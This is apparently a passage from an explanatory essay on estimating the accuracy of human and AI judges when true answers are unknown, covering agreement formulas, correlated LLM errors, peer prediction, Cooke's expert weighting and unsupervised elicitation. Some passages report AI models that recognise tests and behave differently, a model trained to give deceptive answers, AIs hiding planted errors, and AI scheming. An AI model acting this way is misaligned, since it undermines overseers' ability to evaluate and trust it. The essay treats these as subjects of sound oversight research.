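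c₁₂ = a₁a₂, c₁₃ = a₁a₃ and c₂₃ = a₂a₃.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels a₂ and a₃ and leaves a₁². Therefore

a₁ = √(c₁₂·c₁₃/c₂₃),

and the other two judges have formulas of the same form.

Suppose the judges' accuracies are 80%, 70% and 70%, so their values of *a* are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Then c₁₂ and c₁₃ are 0.24 and c₂₃ is 0.16. The agreement rate is (1 + c)/2, so the first judge agrees with each of the others in 62% of cases, and those two agree with each other in 58%. A supervisor who sees only these three agreement rates can calculate √(0.24 × 0.24/0.16) = 0.6 and conclude that the first judge is right 80% of the time. The same calculation gives 70% for each of the others.

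Agreement between two judges is not enough to estimate how accurate each one is. An agreement rate of 62% fits accuracies of 80% and 70%, but also 100% and 62%. The DSM-5 field trials had two clinicians see each patient, so their agreement rates can't be used to estimate the clinicians' accuracy.

### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that the judges' errors are independent. They won't be if some prisoners are harder to judge than others, because all three judges will then tend to be wrong about the same people, even if they have never met.

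The simple formula also assumes that each judge is equally accurate on prisoners who would commit a violent crime and on those who wouldn't, and that most of the judges do better than chance. If all three reversed every answer, their accuracies would be 20%, 30% and 30%, but they would agree exactly as often as before. If one judge is right exactly half the time, the formulas for the other two divide by zero.

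The method also needs many cases. With 1,000 prisoners, the estimate for the best judge in the example would typically be off by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if the supervisor knew the outcomes. With 100 prisoners, it would be off by about 11 points.

Now suppose the two weaker judges learned the job from the same mentor and share some of his mistakes. Each is still right 70% of the time, but they are now both wrong in 20% of cases instead of 9%, so they agree in 80%. The best judge's errors are still independent of theirs, so the best judge still agrees with each of them in 62% of cases.

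| | True accuracy | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if judges 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| Judge 2 | 70% | 70% | 89% |
| Judge 3 | 70% | 70% | 89% |

The formula now ranks the best judge last because it treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy. When the two weaker judges make the same mistake and the best judge doesn't, their estimated accuracy rises and the best judge's falls.

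The supervisor can't detect the shared errors from the three agreement rates alone, because some set of three accuracies fits those rates perfectly. Adding a fourth judge allows a check: if all four make independent errors, the products c₁₂c₃₄, c₁₃c₂₄ and c₁₄c₂₃ must be equal. Suppose the fourth judge is also right 80% of the time and shares no errors with anyone. The three products are then 0.058, 0.058 and 0.216, so the supervisor can tell that some judges share errors, but not which ones. The same agreement rates would arise if judges 2 and 3 were independent and 89% accurate while judges 1 and 4 were 65% accurate and shared errors.

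### Dawid and Skene, and later methods

The statisticians Dawid and Skene took up this problem in 1979, and perhaps nobody had formally addressed it before them, according to Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*. Their method can handle more than two possible answers, and it lets a judge be better at recognizing one kind of case than another. In practice, it usually works like this:

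1. Take the majority's answer in each case as a provisional answer key.
2. Calculate each judge's error rates against that key.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer in each case, giving more weight to the judges who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure can settle on a solution that is better than similar solutions but not the best overall. Later researchers developed *spectral* methods, which avoid the repeated guessing. These methods put the judges' pairwise results in a square table and look for one number per judge, such that multiplying any two judges' numbers gives the entry for that pair. This extends the three-judge formula to any number of judges and uses all the pairs at once. The name comes from the branch of algebra used to find those numbers.

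Jaffe and colleagues extended this approach to judges who are better at spotting dangerous prisoners than harmless ones. They first subtract each judge's average answer. The entry for judges *i* and *j* is then

(1 − b²)(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1),

where π is the average of a judge's accuracy on the dangerous prisoners and on the harmless ones, and *b* is the share of prisoners who are dangerous minus the share who aren't. Pairs of judges can't reveal *b*, but the average product of three judges' answers can. Jaffe and colleagues prove that their estimates approach the truth as cases accumulate, but only if the judges' errors are independent.

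Some methods tolerate a little dependence. According to *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013), spectral methods are robust to a "cartel", a biased subgroup among the advisers. That helps if five commissioners out of fifty share a prejudice, but not if forty-five do. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), Platanios, Poon and colleagues added logical rules, such as that an item can belong to only one of several categories. On four real datasets, their estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracy. Their method depends on classifiers being more likely to be right when they agree, which was presumably true of those datasets.

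Researchers now apply the same methods to panels of AI judges, and *AGORA* (2026) identifies another weakness in this use. Dawid and Skene's model sorts answers into a fixed set of categories. If the quality of an answer is a matter of degree, the model is wrong, and more data won't correct the error because the estimates only get closer to the best fit that fixed categories allow.

### AI models make the same mistakes

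A supervisor could assemble a panel of AI models from different companies and hope that their errors are independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another set, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

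Models from the same company made more similar errors. Errors were also more similar among more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from two accurate models. The models in these studies are no longer the most capable, but the trend gives little reason to expect newer models' errors to be more independent.

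Some of this similarity may have innocent causes. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and if the answer key contains a mistake, two models that answer correctly will count as sharing an error. But any correlation between errors distorts the result of the three-judge formula, whatever its cause.

Shared errors also affect how models grade each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

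This could have serious consequences in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews if 20 firms ranked them at random. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been poorly qualified, so this doesn't show that the models were all wrong about them. But if one model misjudged an applicant, applying elsewhere would probably not help much.

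Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

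The nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method was right on 70.7% of all the items, while a simple majority vote was right on 72%.

Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth about twice as many independent judges as a panel of AI models. But the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so an error that most people share would have counted as correct.

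Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Suppose two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share of false claims that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both will accept about 4.2% of them. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another company might lower ρ to 0.26, which would reduce the figure to 3.3%. But if the replacement accepts 15% of false claims, the figure rises to 4.3%, even with the lower ρ.

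Gorbett and colleagues found something similar in 15 real models, using two techniques for reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one technique, pairing models from different families lowered the rate of shared false acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, even though the errors had become less correlated.

### A judge trained by the other judges

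An AI trained on experts' decisions is an especially poor choice of third judge, because it learns the errors that the experts share. Suppose a board's commissioners share a rule of thumb that is right for 70% of prisoners. Each commissioner follows the rule in 80% of cases and decides the opposite in a random 20%, so each is right 62% of the time. An AI trained on their decisions learns to always follow the rule, so it is right 70% of the time.

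Any two commissioners will agree in 68% of cases, and the AI will agree with each of them in 80%. The three-judge formula then gives the AI an accuracy of √(0.6 × 0.6/0.36) = 1, or 100%, and the commissioners 80%. These figures measure how often each judge follows the rule, because the formula can't distinguish the truth from anything else the judges' answers have in common.

Suppose a new commissioner, who has read the research on reoffending, ignores the rule and is right 80% of the time. If her errors are independent of the rule's, the formula will estimate her accuracy at 62%, the lowest on the board. Adding a hundred more commissioners like the existing ones wouldn't change any of these figures. The fourth-judge check wouldn't reveal the error either, because all the agreement rates are exactly consistent with one another.

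AI models trained separately can have the same problem. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that models may agree because they reasoned independently, because they saw the same test questions in training, or because similar training gave them similar ways of deciding, so agreement alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Statistical corrections for known biases don't solve this. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) examines methods that claim to estimate and remove an AI judge's bias, such as a preference for long answers. If a judge prefers long answers, those answers may be better or the judge may be biased, and its verdicts are the same in both cases. The size of the correction therefore comes from the researcher's assumptions. However, researchers can measure a preference for whichever answer appears first by swapping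 the order.

### What logic alone can rule out

A supervisor can still work out which accuracies are possible without assuming independence. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, considers every answer key a test could have and keeps only the combinations of scores that fit the judges' answers.

His main example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers. Two judges, GPT-4 and the researchers who built the dataset, decided which answer in each pair was better or called a tie.

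| | First better | Second better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose a supervisor requires judges to be right at least 70% of the time on each type of pair. GPT-4 said "first better" 4 times. If it met this standard, the first answer was better in at most 5 pairs, since 4 out of 6 is only 67%. By the same reasoning, there were at most 4 ties. The researchers said "second better" 10 times, so if they met the standard, the second answer was better in at most 14 pairs. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 pairs, so at least one of the judges fell short, whatever the right answers were.

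*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this into an alarm that never goes off falsely. The alarm doesn't identify the judge at fault, and it can miss judges who are very inaccurate. If all the judges give the same answers, their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%. An AI that closely copies its experts would therefore rarely set off the alarm, however wrong they all were.

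Gorbett and colleagues get somewhat further by asking two models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If they also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the supervisor can be sure of 6 shared errors without knowing any arithmetic. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the supervisor can't tell that the claim both models accept is the false one.

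In these tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. The check finds far fewer errors when a model has been trained to answer opposite claims consistently. When such a model is wrong, it tends to accept the false claim and reject the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

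Sometimes no expert knows the right answer, but each can recognize certain wrong ones. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from such judgments.

Suppose each case has *K* possible diagnoses, each belonging to a different specialty. The supervisor picks a specialist at random and asks whether the diagnosis is the one in that specialist's field. If the answer is no, the supervisor checks whether the AI chose the diagnosis that the specialist ruled out. An AI that is right never will have. An AI that is wrong has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong diagnoses, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them, so it is caught with probability 1/(K − 1). If the AI avoids the excluded diagnosis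 in a share *q* of these cases,

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four possible diagnoses, an AI that avoids the excluded one 90% of the time is right 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70% of the time.

Each exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so the supervisor needs n(1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) exclusions to match the precision of *n* full answers. That is almost four times as many in this example, and 71 times as many for an AI that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

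Yin and colleagues tested the method on existing exams, using the answer keys to simulate the specialists. On medical licensing questions, 300 exclusions gave an average estimate of 92.7%, the same as the accuracy measured from the full answer key. On a harder general exam, the average was close to the measured accuracy, but the three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of over 12 points. The researchers also used exclusions instead of full answers to improve AI systems automatically, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones.

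Unlike the simulated specialists, real ones make mistakes. Suppose each specialist in the four-diagnosis example misses 20% of the patients who have the disease they specialize in. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the estimate falls from 70% to about 59%, because some of the AI's correct answers are counted as errors. If the AI misses the same patients as the specialists, the estimate is about 72%, so it barely reflects the shared errors.

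The method is of little use to a parole board, because when there are only two possible answers, ruling out one is the same as giving the other. It could be useful for complicated diagnoses that cross several specialties, provided each specialist can reliably rule diagnoses out.

### Paying for honest answers

Experts may also give poor answers because they have no reason to try, or because they prefer to say what their employer wants to hear. Economists have designed payment rules that reward honest answers even when nobody will ever learn the truth.

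In *peer prediction*, a person earns more when their answer helps to predict someone else's. Suppose forensic psychiatrists judge whether defendants were delusional at the moment of a killing. They say yes in 30% of cases, and when one says yes, a second says yes 60% of the time. A psychiatrist could be paid

log(chance of the colleague's answer, given hers / chance of the colleague's answer overall).

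If she believes a defendant was delusional and says so, she can expect to earn 0.6 × log(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. If she says no, she can expect to lose about 0.27, because her colleague will probably say yes.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this idea to language models. A small model scores each model's answer by how much it helps predict another model's answer. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. AI judges did worse than guessing when they assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times larger.

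This is good evidence that peer prediction can discourage a model from lying, but not evidence about mistakes that all the models share. If all psychiatrists mistake the same mannerism for a sign of delusion, their answers will predict each other well, and peer prediction will reward them for those wrong answers.

The mathematical guarantee also requires the participants to have the same background beliefs or to come from a large and varied group. It doesn't cover collusion. Commissioners who secretly agreed to call every tall prisoner dangerous would predict each other perfectly. Models trained on the same experts might give coordinated answers without colluding, because of their shared training.

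Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a scoring rule in which people also predict how others will answer. It gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of psychiatrists say that a defendant was faking, but on average they expected only 20% to say so. The main part of the score for that answer is log(0.4/0.2), or about 0.69. For the majority's answer, it is log(0.6/0.8), or about −0.29.

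Honesty is rewarded because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the defendant was faking will usually expect more people to share that view than the rest of the group expects, and so will expect it to be surprisingly common. The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same beliefs and updates them rationally, and that there are many respondents.

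*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms, a third of which didn't exist. The scores heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize the invented items, and paying people according to their scores made their answers more truthful. Honesty and accuracy are nearly the same in this test because people know whether they recognize a name, whereas a psychiatrist can give an honest opinion about a defendant and still be wrong.

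Scientific American's *Hive Mind* describes a related method, called "surprisingly popular", that can sometimes correct a majority's mistake. It uses the same two kinds of answer to choose between the options. Suppose 60% of commissioners think prisoners with an old burglary conviction are dangerous and expect 90% of their colleagues to agree. The other 40% have read research showing that these prisoners are usually harmless. They know most of their colleagues haven't read it, so they expect 80% to say "dangerous". On average, the commissioners predict that 14% will say "harmless". The actual figure is 40%, more than predicted, so the method selects "harmless".

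This is an advantage over averaging, but it depends on a minority that knows the truth and knows it is outnumbered. If nobody on the board has read the research, the method has no hidden knowledge to find. A minority can also be outnumbered and wrong. If 10% of doctors believe in a worthless treatment and everyone else expects only 2% to believe in it, that belief is surprisingly popular too. MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page lists projects that apply these ideas to harder judgments in medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting.

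### Predicting what good forecasters will predict

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose a simpler rule for questions such as how many lives a policy would save. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups and pay each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best strategy is to do the same.

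The weakness is that any forecast can score well if everyone expects it. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. They could all guess zero, all give the 100 million that a quick search suggests, or all build serious models and arrive at 500 million. Once the group settles on one of these answers, nobody gains by departing from it alone. The researchers show that only the careful answer is stable if at least one person will always do the work, the others know this, and they expect careful work to lead everyone to the same answer.

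The rule can also discourage people from using information that others lack. Large teams that share what they find reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. A harder problem arises when a forecaster thinks everyone else is biased. A commissioner who believed her colleagues exaggerated the danger posed by burglars would earn more by exaggerating it too.

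Karger and colleagues tested the rule in a randomized experiment on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters paid under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those paid for matching the actual outcome, and both groups beat a control group with neither incentive. In a second study, two groups of highly accurate forecasters used the method to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The two groups largely agreed, and the researchers judge that the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. Nobody can check the estimates directly, because we can't observe how many people would have died under different policies. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using the method for risks to humanity's survival, because forecasts of those risks are only useful before the outcome is known.

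The method works best with forecasters who have strong track records, since people then have good reason to expect careful and unbiased forecasts from the other group. A parole board has no such records for the prisoners it refuses, so it would have to choose forecasters by their accuracy on other questions whose answers became known.

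## Testing where answers are known and extrapolating

A supervisor who can't check a judge's answers to the questions that matter can test it on similar questions with known answers, and trust it on the rest if it scores well. A parole board might test an AI on prisoners the board released five years ago before using the AI's ratings for prisoners it may refuse. Goldberg similarly assumed that his results would carry over to settings where outcomes aren't known.

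### What a score can show

Suppose the AI is right about 24 of 30 released prisoners, or 80%. Luck could account for part of that score. An AI with a true accuracy of 61% would have about a 1 in 40 chance of getting 24 or more right, and one with a true accuracy of 92% would have about a 1 in 40 chance of getting 24 or fewer. The score is therefore compatible with any accuracy from about 61% to 92%. Estimating the accuracy to within 5 points would take about 250 prisoners.

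A larger test doesn't remove the doubt about whether released prisoners resemble refused ones. Suppose the AI is right in 90% of straightforward cases and 40% of difficult ones. If the test contains 24 straightforward cases and 6 difficult ones, the AI will get about 24 of the 30 right. But if four in five of the refused prisoners are difficult cases, its accuracy on them will be only 50%, well below the range the test suggested.

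If the files show which cases are difficult, the supervisor can score easy and difficult cases separately and adjust for the different mix among refused prisoners. Like other corrections for refused prisoners, this can fail if the board acted on something that isn't in the files.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, then at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known version of this strategy in the 1980s. Governments and companies have since used his "classical model" to combine experts' estimates of nuclear accident risks, volcanic hazards and the melting of ice sheets. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the procedure:

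1. Analysts collect *seed questions* from the experts' field. The analysts know the answers, or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For each seed question and each question of real interest, every expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest.
3. A calibration score measures how well these chances match the true answers to the seed questions.
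4. An information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are.
5. The analysts multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.
6. The analysts average the experts' probability distributions using these weights. They choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

One seed question, from a study of food poisoning, was how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200.

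An expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four ranges, with chances of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If *p* is the stated chance of a range and *s* is the share of the *N* true answers that fell in it, the analysts calculate

T = 2N × (sum over the four ranges of s·log(s/p)).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Two experts who answered 20 seed questions might do as follows:

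| | Lowest range | Second range | Third range | Highest range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if perfectly calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

Expert B is overconfident, because 8 of the 20 answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2. The information score is the average over the questions of

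sum over the four ranges of p·log(p/r),

where *r* is the share of the plausible values that the range covers. Suppose B's narrower ranges earn an information score of 1.6 and A's earn 0.8. The products are then about 0.01 and 0.66, so A gets 99% of the weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would get none.

### How well the weights carry over

Researchers seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about, so they test the weights on seed questions they have held back. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions in each of 33 studies and scored the combined forecast on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of the studies.

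*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since their average calibration score was slightly lower (0.43 against 0.54).

About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level, even though the questions came from their own fields. To check whether some experts were really better than others, the researchers shuffled the answers within each panel, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. The real experts differed much more than the imaginary ones, although the researchers estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

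One of their results is useful even to a supervisor with no seed questions. The simplest way to combine experts' forecasts is to average their middle estimates. The typical error of that average was 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted forecast and 1.46 times that of an equally weighted forecast, which averages the experts' full probability distributions and takes the middle of the result. Most of the improvement over the simple average therefore came from asking experts for ranges and averaging their full distributions. In the *Salmonella* example, the average of the experts' middle estimates was 533, while the middle of the equally weighted distribution was close to 200.

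### What the critics dispute

Early comparisons favored Cooke's method partly because of how researchers ran them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers judged the method by its own scoring formula, on the same questions that had set the weights. Testing it on questions held back from the weighting fixes only the second problem. Colson and Cooke do cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues that used a different measure. In 74% of 75 million predictions on held-back questions, the middle of the performance-weighted forecast was closer to the truth than that of the equally weighted one.

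Researchers also disagree about how to hold questions back. Clemen left out one seed question at a time and found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

Cooke argues that leaving out one question biases the test against his method. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another thinks 20%. If the coin has landed heads and tails equally often, the experts have equal records, and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail makes the first expert's record look four times better, so the forecast for tails becomes 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. The researchers score this forecast on the tail they left out. Leaving out a head likewise lowers the forecast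 for heads to 32%.

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes Bolger and Rowe's objection that the weights are themselves uncertain, a problem that equal weights avoid. A reply to Bolger and Rowe, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), criticizes them for not using the extensive public data on experts' performance.

Calleo identifies a newer problem with the calibration score, which treats seed questions as independent even though they often have something in common. If all 20 questions are about arrest rates in different cities in 2020, and an unforeseen pandemic lowers arrests everywhere, a well-calibrated expert could get a terrible score because of that one event. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score failed up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. In three real studies, sets of 18 to 21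 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Some of the experts who failed in Cooke's data may therefore have been better calibrated than they looked.

Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't solve this. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can be worth more than about 15 independent ones. A test of an AI on thousands of former prisoners could have a similar weakness if they all left prison in the same city and year.

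None of these studies could test the forecasts the experts had been hired to make. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' performance depends on something specific to the seed questions, the results might not extend to the questions of interest. A parole board would face the same problem if it chose commissioners by how well they estimated arrest rates, because someone can know those rates well and still be poor at judging which prisoner is dangerous.

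### Planting cases

A supervisor can test an AI under realistic conditions by mixing cases with known answers into its ordinary work. These *planted cases* can also test the people who check the AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, proposes an exercise in which one team gets an AI to hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to find them with an AI's help. The organizers would record which kinds of error went unnoticed and which review methods worked best.

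Reviewers can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose they find 15 of 20 planted errors, along with 30 real ones. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the reviewers have found 75% of the real errors, so there were about 40 in total and 10 remain. But if the real errors are subtler and the reviewers find only 30% of them, there were 100 in total and 70 remain, even though the reviewers would see the same counts.

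People can plant only errors that they recognize as errors. If everyone on a parole board believes that an old burglary conviction makes a prisoner dangerous, none of them will write a test case that treats that belief as a mistake. Outside researchers might, so it helps to have people with different training write some of the cases.

An AI might also behave differently if it can tell a case is a test. In *Alignment is not solved*, a 2026 essay, Jan Leike of Anthropic reports early signs of this in the company's models. Anthropic removed a set of training data that had made one model much more aware of being tested, and the model became less aware and better behaved. Leike's best guess is that test awareness has had only a minor effect on the results.

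### Waiting for answers

If a question will be answered later, a supervisor can save the AI's prediction and mark it when the outcome arrives. To avoid the wait in research, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using projects that were completed after a model's training data ended, so that the model can't have read the results. An older model can be tested on more of these projects, but its results may not hold for the newest model.

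Scoring predictions as the answers come in can be very misleading. Suppose an AI predicts whether each of 1,000 parolees will be arrested within three years. After six months, police have arrested 100 of them. Those are the only settled cases, because everyone else could still be arrested. An AI that predicted an arrest for all 1,000 would have a perfect score, even if two-thirds of them were not arrested within the three years. The supervisor has to wait the full three years, or ask for six-month predictions too and accept that these test a somewhat different skill.

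### Training on easy questions

Developers can use the same strategy to train a model. In *easy-to-hard generalization*, they train it on questions that people can mark and hope it also does well on harder ones. In *unsupervised elicitation*, they try to draw out knowledge already in the model without using any correct answers, often by looking for answers that are consistent with one another.

Both approaches have done well in experiments, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that the test questions were too convenient. They built datasets with three difficulties that real work is likely to have, and tested a range of methods on two Llama models that had only been pretrained.

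Some methods used only prompts. In one, the model labeled a set of examples, then labeled the same examples again using its first labels as a guide. Other methods used a *probe*, a simple formula that computes an answer from the model's internal activity. To train one without correct answers, the researchers ended each claim once with "true" or "yes" and once with "false" or "no". They looked for a pattern in the activity that gave the two versions confident and opposite scores, because a claim and its denial can't both be true. For the easy-to-hard method, they trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers was larger.

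The first difficulty was a distraction, because patterns other than truth can also separate a claim from its denial. The model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a math problem after reading that a professor agreed with one of them, picked at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation made much less difference. In another test, the model had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. With nearly every method, its answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth.

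This is a serious problem for parole or psychiatric prognosis. When a model reads a prisoner's file, the most prominent pattern may be whether a parole board would consider him dangerous. A method that looks for consistent answers could pick out the board's likely judgment instead of the truth.

The second difficulty was a lopsided training set. The researchers asked models to tell harmful sequences of computer commands from safe ones, and varied the share of safe sequences in the training data. They measured how often a method ranked a safe sequence above a harmful one, where guessing would give 50%. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached 87% on the larger model, but no other method did better than 75%. On the smaller model, it reached only 67%. Lopsided data didn't always hurt performance, since some probes did as well or better on math when all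 the solutions in their training data were wrong.

The third difficulty was a set of questions with no checkable answer. The researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the math and middling scores to the opinions. To measure this, they calculated

relative confidence = ½M / (½M + ½P + ¼D²),

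where *M* and *P* are the variances of the math and political scores and *D* is the difference between their averages. If every opinion got the same score as the average math solution, this would be 100%. If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, it would be 50%.

Several methods were good at ranking right math solutions above wrong ones, but every method's relative confidence was below 60%. If the averages were equal, the political scores would then be at least 82% as spread out as the math scores. A parole board using such a method might get equally confident answers about whether a man will be arrested and whether the risk he poses is "unreasonable", although the second question is partly a value judgment.

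The researchers also tried combining many probes, and combining unsupervised training with easy questions. These combinations sometimes helped, but none worked reliably. An unsupervised probe finds a pattern without identifying which end of it means "true". The researchers used the correct answers to decide this, so the results might be even worse without them.

The study didn't cover methods that retrain the whole model, and its models were much weaker than today's best. Canavan and colleagues also admit that mixing math with politics is unrealistic. But their main warning, that a method like this can fail unnoticed where no one has the answers, doesn't depend on the model.

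### Can AI do alignment research?

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, may soon depend on this kind of extrapolation. A leading proposal for controlling AI far more capable than people is to have AI do more and more of this research. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could lead developers to trust a dangerous system, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research.

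They call a task *crisp* if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since people can recognize a bus in a photograph without being able to define what makes it one. A fuzzy task is *hard to supervise* when people's judgment of the results is systematically flawed. The argument then goes as follows:

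1. Before deploying a new AI, developers need an overall safety assessment. This is an estimate of the chance that the AI is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be calibrated, and it has to show that the risk is low.
2. Producing it involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Developers can't safely give the AI a chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to study proxies, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share the same flaws.
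3. Since people's judgment on these tasks is systematically flawed, the research will contain errors that reviewers miss, whether people or AIs do it.
4. Errors in AI research will probably be harder to find. Training an AI on human approval leaves the mistakes that people tend to overlook. AIs may also make unfamiliar mistakes, repeat one another's errors, produce more work than people can check, and use arguments that people can't follow.
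5. Other sciences correct their errors over time. Physicists once widely believed that light traveled through an invisible "aether", but they gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory. In alignment, a company might deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake.
6. AI researchers therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and training them on human approval can't ensure that. Either their skill on easier tasks must carry over, or supervisors need better ways to check the work, such as breaking it into parts.

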